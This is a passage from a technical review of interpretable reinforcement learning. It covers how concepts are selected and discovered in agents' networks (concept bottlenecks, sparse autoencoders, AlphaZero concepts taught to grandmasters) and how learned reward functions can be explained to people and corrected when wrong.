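|---|---|---|
| Squares 1 and 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| Squares 2 and 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

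The concept "the square is even" merges only squares with identical Q-values, so its abstraction error is zero. The concept "the number is divisible by 3" merges square 1 with squares 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 on square 1 but 8.1 on square 2, so this concept's abstraction error is 1.9.

The best policy that uses the second concept stays on square 3 and moves right from the others. Under this policy, squares 1 to 4 are worth 9.1, 9, 10 and 8.19, so only squares 1 and 4 lose value. The bound of 380 is far too loose to predict these losses, but the abstraction error can still rank sets of concepts if a lower error tends to go with a better policy.

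#### The selection algorithm

Decision-relevant selection (DRS) needs an ordinary policy first, trained without concepts. The algorithm estimates that policy's Q-values, records the states it visits and computes the Q-distance for each pair. It then picks at most $k$ concepts so as to minimise the total Q-distance between the pairs that remain merged:

$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D(s,s')\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j \le k, \quad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')]$$

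Here $x_j$ is 1 if the algorithm picks concept $j$, and $Y_{s,s'}$ can be 1 only if some chosen concept differs between the two states. Another constraint requires the chosen concepts to separate a minimum share of the state pairs where the first policy takes different actions. Raman and colleagues set this share at 75%.

The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But the algorithm took less than ten minutes in every experiment because agents visit few of the possible combinations. For Pong, the list had 228 concepts, but the agent saw only 1,951 distinct combinations of them in 200,000 steps.

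Raman and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the set with the smallest possible abstraction error. The proof assumes no minimum share and requires an extra constraint that forces the algorithm to separate the most distant pairs first. They dropped this constraint in the experiments because it made the CartPole policy worse, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

#### Results

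The researchers compared DRS with three other ways of choosing a quarter of the concepts on the list: picking at random, picking those that vary most, and greedily picking those that predict the Q-values. When the concept values were exact, DRS did 159% better than the best alternative in CartPole, 44% better in an insulin-dosing simulator, 28% better in MiniGrid and 5% better in Boxing.

DRS did poorly in Pong, but when a network had to predict the concepts from images, DRS reached the best result there as well. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts DRS chose are more robust to prediction errors, but they give no direct evidence for this.

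In MiniGrid, DRS consistently picked concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which makes sense because that direction determines where "forward" moves it. The variance and greedy methods left these concepts out.

A test on photographs of birds is less informative. Researchers usually use 112 hand-picked concepts from the dataset's 312. DRS picked the same 112, but so did the method that takes the concepts that vary most, so the result doesn't show that Q-distance helps. Classifying a bird also doesn't involve a sequence of actions.

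The selected concepts are also less readable than the word "concept" suggests. Most are thresholds, such as whether the paddle is above the middle of the screen. A quarter of the Pong list comes to 57 such conditions, and nobody tested whether people can follow a policy that uses them.

#### Letting a language model write the list

A language model can propose the concepts instead. Mao and colleagues trained a robot arm that learned to reproduce outlines of objects. They gave GPT-4 the task description "Open the microwave door", and it returned "microwave door handle". A vision model then drew the handle's outline, or segmentation mask, in each camera image, so nobody had to list concepts or label images.

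A concept can have the right name but the wrong mask. The researchers measured how well the drawn masks overlapped the true ones, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. This averaged 0.91 for an object the arm had to lift, 0.23 for the microwave handle and 0.007 for a knob. Their method still beat the alternatives on the knob task. If the knob masks were as bad during training as in this check, the network learned to outline areas labelled "knob" that were hardly ever the knob.

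Masks like these also come from the description of the task. They can't reveal an idea that the policy developed during training.

### Discovering concepts inside the network

#### Clusters

The simplest way to find unlisted concepts is to group similar activations. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) did this with agents that play Go on a seven-by-seven board. Each agent's network turns a position into 128 numbers. The K-means algorithm then sorts the positions into 64 clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its positions.

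Pravetz then trained a second policy that sees only the cluster's number. This is a concept bottleneck whose concepts nobody defined. The second policy won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

This result is weaker than it looks because GnuGo is easy to exploit on such a small board. Another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games even though every position fell into the same cluster, which meant the second policy received the same input whatever the board looked like.

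The same method failed in Breakout, where the score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, which is what random play earns. According to Pravetz, this happened because the clusters group frames that look alike, while the right move depends on where the ball is heading. Each state can also belong to only one cluster, so a highway state could be "boxed in" or "exit ahead", but not both.

#### Sparse autoencoders

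A sparse autoencoder allows several concepts to be present at once. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has units, because networks seem to store more quantities than they have units by letting them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Training minimises

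$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert f_i \rvert$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes active features, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active.

Suppose a layer of the highway network has two units, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "car ahead", (0, 1) for "left lane taken" and (0.6, 0.8) for "boxed in". The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and also exactly 2 times the third. The penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first description and $2\lambda$ for the second, so training favours "boxed in". Training needs no labels, but it also doesn't use the agent's actions, so it favours "boxed in" even if the rest of the network treats "car ahead" and "left lane taken" separately.

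*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent trained to sort shapes into buckets in a game, deals with this by adding a third term to the loss. The term penalises errors in predicting the agent's action scores from $f$ with a linear function, which pushes the autoencoder to keep information that matters for behaviour.

Chess programs have been a common subject since at least *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024). The most detailed recent study, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), examines Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same self-play approach as AlphaZero. Its network plays at grandmaster level even without search.

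They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's *output* from its input through a few active features. A similar module handled the attention layers, which move information between squares. With both, the researchers could follow a calculation from one feature to the next by removing a feature and measuring how later features and move probabilities changed.

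In their main example, White can give checkmate in one move, but Leela's network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers traced this to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of a pawn on g2. They present this as a possible source of the program's blind spots, based on one position chosen as an illustration.

For language models, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed sparse autoencoder to track what training changes. *SAEPO* (2026) freezes an autoencoder before training, then uses its features during training to decide how much credit each token gets for the outcome. A fixed dictionary of features makes different stages of training comparable, but it has no entry for a feature that reinforcement learning creates later. Such a feature would end up in the reconstruction error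 and would probably go unnoticed.

### Can people learn a concept that a network discovered?

AlphaZero is a good place to look for ideas that people don't have, because it plays better than any human and was trained without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* had already used matrix factorisation to find interpretable factors in AlphaZero's activations without labels. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

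#### Mining the search

When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and settles on the best. The researchers took the preferred line and a rejected one, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that is higher along the preferred line at every step:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

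Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected lines. In practice the inequality needs a positive margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations over two steps are (3, 1) and (4, 1) on the preferred line, and (1, 2) and (2, 3) on the rejected one. The first unit is higher by 2 on the preferred line at both steps, so the solution with the smallest total weight uses only that unit.

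A real layer has thousands of units, so many directions could fit one pair of lines by accident. The researchers added more constraints by including rejected lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

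They also chose starting positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. In these positions, two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

#### Filtering for teachability

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept:

1. Find more positions in which the same $v$ separates the preferred line from a rejected one. These are the concept's *prototypes*.
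2. Choose a student that doesn't know the concept. This is the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the others.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts the paper illustrates, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

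But students who studied prototypes also did better on *random* positions than students who had studied random positions. Prototypes may be more instructive examples of good chess, in which case only part of the improvement comes from the particular concept.

#### Filtering for novelty

The second filter compared the concept with human play. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each: $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the error in rebuilding $v$ from $k$ human directions minus the error in rebuilding it from $k$ of AlphaZero's:

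$$\min_\beta \Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h \Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a \Bigr\rVert^2$$

A concept passed only if the score was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The researchers applied this to two late layers in which AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions than human games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). The inputs showed no such difference, so a wider variety of positions probably doesn't explain it. However, the score measures what is unusual in human games, and grandmasters may know an idea well but seldom get the chance to play it.

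#### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

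| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error is too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls in whole numbers of puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper suggests.

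It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted them to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers controlled for this in the student programs by using training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have shown whether the concepts mattered.

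In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

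### Naming what was discovered

Schut and colleagues could not give this concept a clear name. Their best attempt describes tactics that use the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which would fit much of good chess. They concede that it isn't obvious what the two published puzzles for this concept have in common. They also linked the new concepts to known ones in a graph, where this one was connected to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links suggest the subject but would not help a player find the move, so if the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from examples.

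Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing down what those inputs have in common. The name fits those inputs but may not fit any others that activate the feature.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, replaced the person with a rule. Their subjects are three robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Such policies learn mainly from demonstrations, but the method needs only their activations. The researchers fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and computed two numbers for each feature and concept:

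- *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations at which the concept is true.
- *Recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature is active.

A feature gets a name only if both numbers are high enough, and keeps it only if they stay high on new recordings, with a precision of at least 0.9. In OpenVLA, one of the policies, names held even on a task the researchers had kept out of the whole procedure. None of OpenVLA's individual neurons qualified for a name under the same rule. Ahmed and colleagues contrast these results with Swann and colleagues' finding that at most one robot feature in ten was general and the rest responded to a narrow set of scenes.

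Even when a feature has high precision, we can't infer much from its being inactive. Suppose a feature is active in 100 frames and the gripper closes next in 95 of them, but the gripper closes 500 times in all. Precision is 0.95 but recall is only 0.19, so the feature misses about four out of five closings.

This matters because Ahmed and colleagues use the features to explain failures. If no feature for "bowl grasped" activates, the explanation is that the policy did not represent a grasp. Yet on the physical robot, linear probes could decode every concept on the list from the activations, including concepts that the sparse features missed. A language model that turned the feature records into short diagnoses identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The researchers attribute the errors to task stages that their list of concepts doesn't cover.

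Lin and colleagues also checked their names with precision and recall. These are some of the features they found in Leela:

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square that the preferred move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square that the preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
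| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The names are most reliable for features like the location of a knight, which are the least interesting because they are already part of the input. Lin and colleagues describe precision as consistently high, particularly for rare tactical patterns, but four of the six tactical features they list have precision below 75%. They attribute the low recall to *feature splitting*, in which the autoencoder divides one human concept among several narrower features.

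All these checks need a list of human concepts, which discovery was supposed to make unnecessary. *Playing Dumb* (2026) needs one even to choose its autoencoder. It studies Maia-2, a model of how people at different levels play chess, and keeps the autoencoder whose features best match 93 labelled concepts, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features capture anything about chess. This selection method gives no weight to features that match good ideas outside those 93.

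### Is a discovered concept real?

#### Removing it

If a policy relies on a concept, removing the concept should worsen its performance. Pravetz tested this by replacing the Go policy's move with a random legal one whenever the position fell into a particular cluster. The most common cluster, number 47, covered 33.0% of positions, and randomising its moves lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Randomising the moves in cluster 16 had the largest effect, lowering the win rate to 51.8%, although the cluster covered only 15.4% of positions. An explanation of this policy based on its most common cluster would have left out cluster 16.

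Pravetz does not describe cluster 16, so nobody knows what it represents. The test shows only that the cluster's positions are critical. Any collection of critical positions would produce a similar drop, even if they had nothing else in common, and Pravetz did not compare the clusters with random groups of the same size.

In a second test, Pravetz changed the cluster number given to the policy, and the move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The cluster number is this policy's only input, so the result shows that different clusters lead to different moves. It doesn't show that the original agent, which had all 128 numbers, groups positions this way.

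#### Turning it up

Steering works in the opposite direction, by forcing a feature to a high value while the policy runs. Ahmed and colleagues did this with 14 OpenVLA features named after movements. For 12 of them, the share of steps in which the arm made the named movement rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Forcing other features to equally high values barely changed this share.

Another policy, π0.5, responded in the opposite way. Turning up the feature for movement in one direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while turning up random features gave a share of 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with supervised probes, so they attribute it to the way this policy encodes its decisions and consider the feature's name correct. The name does describe when the feature is active, but someone who took it to describe the effect of turning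 the feature up would move the arm the wrong way.

Steering is also a crude test. The researchers held each feature at a fixed multiple of its highest recorded value for the whole run, which would never happen in normal use.

#### Finding it again

A real concept should reappear when somebody repeats the search. Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starting points, and 81 to 83% of the named features appeared in both. This figure excludes the unnamed features, which had not passed any test and may well be less stable.

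Pravetz's clusters were much less stable. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two clusterings agree on which pairs of positions belong together, with about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. It averaged 0.214 across three repetitions on the same data. Pravetz points to a more favourable score of 0.587 on a measure of shared information, and argues that only the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. But renumbering clusters doesn't affect the Rand index, so the repetitions must have grouped many positions differently, and a name chosen for cluster 16 might not fit any cluster from a second run of K-means.

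These tests repeat the search on the same trained network. A harder test is whether a separately trained agent develops the same concepts. Pravetz matched the clusters of two Go agents and let one use the other's policy through the matched clusters. That agent won 69.5% of its games. When the clusters were matched at random, it won 48.4% on average, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 96%. A high win rate against this opponent is therefore poor evidence that the match is correct or that the agents share concepts.

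#### Agreeing on what it is

Lin and colleagues asked three chess players, one of them close to a beginner, to rate from 1 to 5 how consistent each feature's activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons. The players evidently saw patterns in the features, but they may not have seen the same patterns, even when they gave the same rating.

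In a stricter test, one person would write the name and another would use it to predict where the feature will be active in new positions. Schut and colleagues could have run a version of this test on AlphaZero's concepts, but they gave each grandmaster a different set to cover more concepts. Their study therefore can't show whether two experts would learn the same thing from the same examples.

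## How can a complex reward function be put into concepts people understand?

Naming the features inside a policy can show how an agent interprets a situation, but not which outcomes it learned to pursue. Those outcomes depend on the reward. If the reward is wrong, even an agent that maximises it perfectly will behave badly. Someone who can see which behaviour is rewarded can correct the reward directly, for example by raising the penalty for tailgating.

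A reward is especially hard to check when nobody wrote it down. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers the reward from a person's behaviour, and the person needs to know what it has inferred to decide what to demonstrate next. Sanneman (2023) calls this two-way exchange "transparent value alignment", which is also the paper's title. The person's behaviour gives the agent evidence about their goals, and explanations show the person what the agent has learned so far.

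### Four ways to describe a reward

Much of this research assumes that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose somebody adds two penalties to the reward of the Fast and Furious car, which then has six weights: +8 for speeding up, +5 for changing lanes, +1 for the right-most lane, −3 for crashing, −6 for tailgating and −4 for braking hard. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) distinguishes four kinds of explanation that would apply here:

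| Explanation | What the person sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The six numbers | How the weights combine to produce behaviour |
| A subset | Speeding up +8, tailgating −6 | Smaller weights, which may matter more in total |
| Abstractions | "Rewards pace, penalises danger" | Differences within each group |
| Behaviour | A clip of the car overtaking instead of following | Which features made overtaking worthwhile |

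Showing just the largest weights makes sense only if the features share a scale. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead of on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight for speed becomes about a hundred times smaller, although the reward is the same.

The abstraction hides the fact that this reward function penalizes crashing less than tailgating. Someone who saw the full list would notice this oddity and might take it for a mistake. It may not be one, because a crash also ends the drive. Even someone who knows every weight can therefore be wrong about what the agent will do.

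### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

Sanneman proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's, and tested them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores, found two: *feature alignment*, or how closely the person's features and weights match the agent's, and *policy alignment*, or how closely the resulting behaviour matches.

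Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each kind. To measure feature alignment, they asked people to rank the features by importance and split the ranking into pairwise comparisons, such as "speeding up counts more than changing lanes". If $W_H$ is the person's set of comparisons and $W_{GT}$ is the true set, the score is

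$$FR = \frac{|W_H \cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H \cup W_{GT}|}$$

Suppose the true order is speeding up, changing lanes, and keeping right, and the person swaps the first two. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, and the rankings share two of them. Together they contain four different comparisons, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

To measure policy alignment, they asked people to carry out the task as well as they could under the reward they had just learned about:

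$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

Here $\xi^*$ is the best possible route, $\xi_H$ is the person's and $\xi^-$ is the worst. If these earn 10, 6 and −10 points, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

A person can do well on one score and badly on the other. Someone who had memorised the points in Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man would rank the features perfectly, but might not expect the agent to go mainly for normal pills. Sanneman and colleagues report that, in the earlier factor analysis, the policy measures were more weakly tied to their factor than the feature measures were to theirs. They suggest this is because the policy measures require people to work out the best behaviour as well as understand the reward.

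People can avoid that extra step by judging behaviour instead of producing it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) check a reward by comparing it with a person's ranking of different behaviours.

### Complete information or a lighter workload?

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. With more features, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Telling them the weights directly worked at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of the weights was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than every other approach except telling them the weights directly. For the most complex rewards, abstractions were also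 associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

Sanneman's experiments also varied two other kinds of complexity, the number of tasks a person had to do at once when given the explanation and the number of agents doing the work. Together, the results suggest a trade-off between giving complete information and limiting workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain, the context and the user. People also gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman suggests that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to follow than a few agents with complicated ones. But these were subjective ratings, which were a poor guide to understanding in the studies of reward bars and saliency maps.

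#### Computing the abstractions

A designer usually groups features by hand. Sanneman and colleagues computed the groups with the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. If $X$ is the original feature, $Z$ is its group and $Y$ is the reward, the method maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term is the number of bits that the group provides about the reward. The second is the explanation's *complexity*, the number of bits that the group provides about the original feature. A single group has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal groups have 1 bit and eight equal groups have 3 bits. A larger $\beta$ gives fewer groups.

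The researchers measured the quality of a grouping by its *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting the reward from the group. Suppose four squares in a grid have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Grouping the two positive rewards together and the two negative ones together gives averages of 0.9 and −0.9, with a distortion of 0.01. Grouping 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 gives averages of zero and a distortion of 0.82. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so they would be about equally hard to read, but the second is useless because it predicts the same reward for every square.

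In the first experiment, 51 people saw heat maps of the rewards in a five-by-five grid. In one grid, the reward fell smoothly with distance from the best square. In the other, it was random. The maps had between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by horizontal or vertical position, which let the researchers vary distortion and complexity separately. The second experiment had 47 people and a reward based on the amount of blue in a colour, which changed either smoothly or in steps. The table shows rank correlations, and "n.s." means not significant:

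| Reward | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (n.s.) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | n.s. | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | n.s. | 0.18 (n.s.) |

When the researchers pooled the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, complexity was significantly related to workload in both.

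A correlation of −0.97 is very high for people's answers, which suggests that the ranking question mostly tested whether participants could read the heat map. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The fitted line for the grids predicts a ranking score of only 0.35 for an explanation with no distortion, and putting the features in a random order would score about a third.

The way an explanation is displayed affects how useful it is. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same grid in which people planned their route, and a better explanation led to significantly better routes. In the colour experiment, people had to look up each colour on a separate map, and a better explanation did not lead to significantly better routes. The fitted workload for an uninformative colour map was 156 points, close to the 164 points for a grid map with 2.5 bits. Putting the explanation where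 people use it may therefore save as much effort as removing most of its detail.

### When the person has a different picture of the world

An agent can also misunderstand a person's reward because the two have different concepts. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard to a fast-food place outside it. She could reach the bakery through an unlocked building, but she thinks it is locked, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude she prefers the fast-food place.

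The researchers turned this into a gridworld with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks as obstacles. Some blocks have light-coloured notches that people can walk through. A person can reach the pink goal without using a notch in one of three grids, but has to use one in the other two. Someone who prefers pink but hasn't understood the notches will go to pink in the first grid and to yellow in the other two.

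Standard inverse reinforcement learning asks which reward $R$ best explains the behaviour $\zeta$, and assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues infer the person's picture of the world, $\tilde T$, at the same time:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

A simplified calculation shows what this changes. Assume that people go to their preferred goal 90% of the time if they think they can reach both, and otherwise go to the one they can reach:

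| Hypothesis | Grid 1: pink | Grid 2: yellow | Grid 3: yellow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't understand | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't understand | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An observer who considers only the first two rows gives pink a probability of 0.009/0.09 = 10%. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely gives it 0.909/1.09 = 83%. The researchers' own models, which used the full routes, showed the same reversal, in which the standard model assigned high probability to the wrong answer and the joint model favored the right one.

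They also give a bound on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

The last factor is 2 if the person is completely wrong about where some move leads, as with a notch. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although the loss cannot exceed 20 because returns lie between −10 and 10. The formula is therefore informative only for slight misunderstandings, and the gridworld is better evidence that the problem can be serious.

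One hundred people watched the same routes and judged what the walker preferred. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said pink, compared with at least 98% in each of the three easier cases. Their answers correlated with the joint model at 0.97 and with the standard model at 0.76, but each correlation uses only four data points. Participants also judged whether the walker had realised that notches were passable. That question may have prompted them to consider a misunderstanding, but 30% still got the preference wrong in the difficult case.

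The researchers gave the joint model only two pictures of the world to consider. Real people can misunderstand a situation in many more ways. A model that allows for every possible misunderstanding could explain almost any behaviour with almost any preference, so somebody still has to decide which misunderstandings are plausible.

### Exposing and repairing a wrong reward

Demonstrations can also leave the reward ambiguous even when the person understands the situation perfectly. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) describes a self-driving car that learns from drivers who always stop for a person walking dogs. The data include no dogs without people. A reward for stopping for people *with* dogs therefore fits the data as well as a reward for stopping for people *or* dogs, but a car that learns the first reward may run over a stray dog.

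Their system, REVEALE, uses explanations to tell such rewards apart:

1. Infer a probability for each possible reward from pairs of trajectories that somebody has ranked.
2. Take the most probable reward and explain its value in a familiar state, using a feature attribution. For a person with a dog, the attribution might give "dog" almost no weight.
3. Ask a human tester whether this reasoning is right.
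4. If it isn't, show the attribution from another likely reward and ask which of the two is better.
5. Discard the rewards that conflict with the answers, and repeat until the explanations pass every test.

The tester can spot the problem from the low weight for "dog" in a familiar scene, without having to imagine a stray dog. More data of the same kind would not have revealed it. When the researchers tested rewards that were weighted sums, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories, although they tried up to 2,048.

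If the reward is a weighted sum, its gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who could write down the correct gradient for one state would specify the whole reward function. Asking the tester to choose between two explanations is more realistic. If the explanations point in random directions, each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average, and seven choices would then eliminate 99% of them. The experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

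Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated environments. The table gives the average reward in situations that differ from the training data. "Signed" explanations are gradients, and "unsigned" ones are saliency maps that show only the size of each gradient.

| Environment | No explanations | Signed | Unsigned | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
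| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Signed explanations helped in every environment. In the dog environment, unsigned explanations gave much worse results than no explanations, because they showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them or drive at them. With $d$ features, up to $2^d$ combinations of signs fit the same unsigned map.

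The paper reports no study with people, and its analysis assumes that the tester's answers are correct. This is a strong assumption, since people in Huber and colleagues' pilot studies misread attributions. For weighted sums, REVEALE assigns zero probability to any reward that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer could permanently rule out the right reward.

#### Showing how the reward would change

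A counterfactual trajectory might be easier for a tester to judge than an attribution. The system takes a piece of behaviour, changes it slightly, and shows the learned reward for both versions. For example, stopping for a person with a dog might earn 10 points. If the person is removed and the car still stops for the dog, the score stays at 10 under the "people or dogs" reward but drops to 0 under the "people with dogs" reward. COViz also compares two futures, but to explain an agent's choice of action. Explaining the reward doesn't require a trained policy. Sanneman and colleagues cite a method by Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) that uses counterfactual demonstrations to explain the key features of a reward.

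Changing one thing at a time is difficult. If the altered car drives more slowly, it also ends up further from the car in front and perhaps in another lane, so a lower score has several possible causes. Editing the person out of the image avoids this problem but can create a scene unlike anything in the training data.

#### Letting the robot name the gap

The machine can also say which feature it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. The researchers model this by giving each feature an attention level $\beta_i$ as well as a weight $\theta_i$:

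$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ makes the demonstration $\tau$ equally likely, so the demonstration contains no information about that weight. The method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. The robot then names these features, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named features a high attention level and the others a low one.

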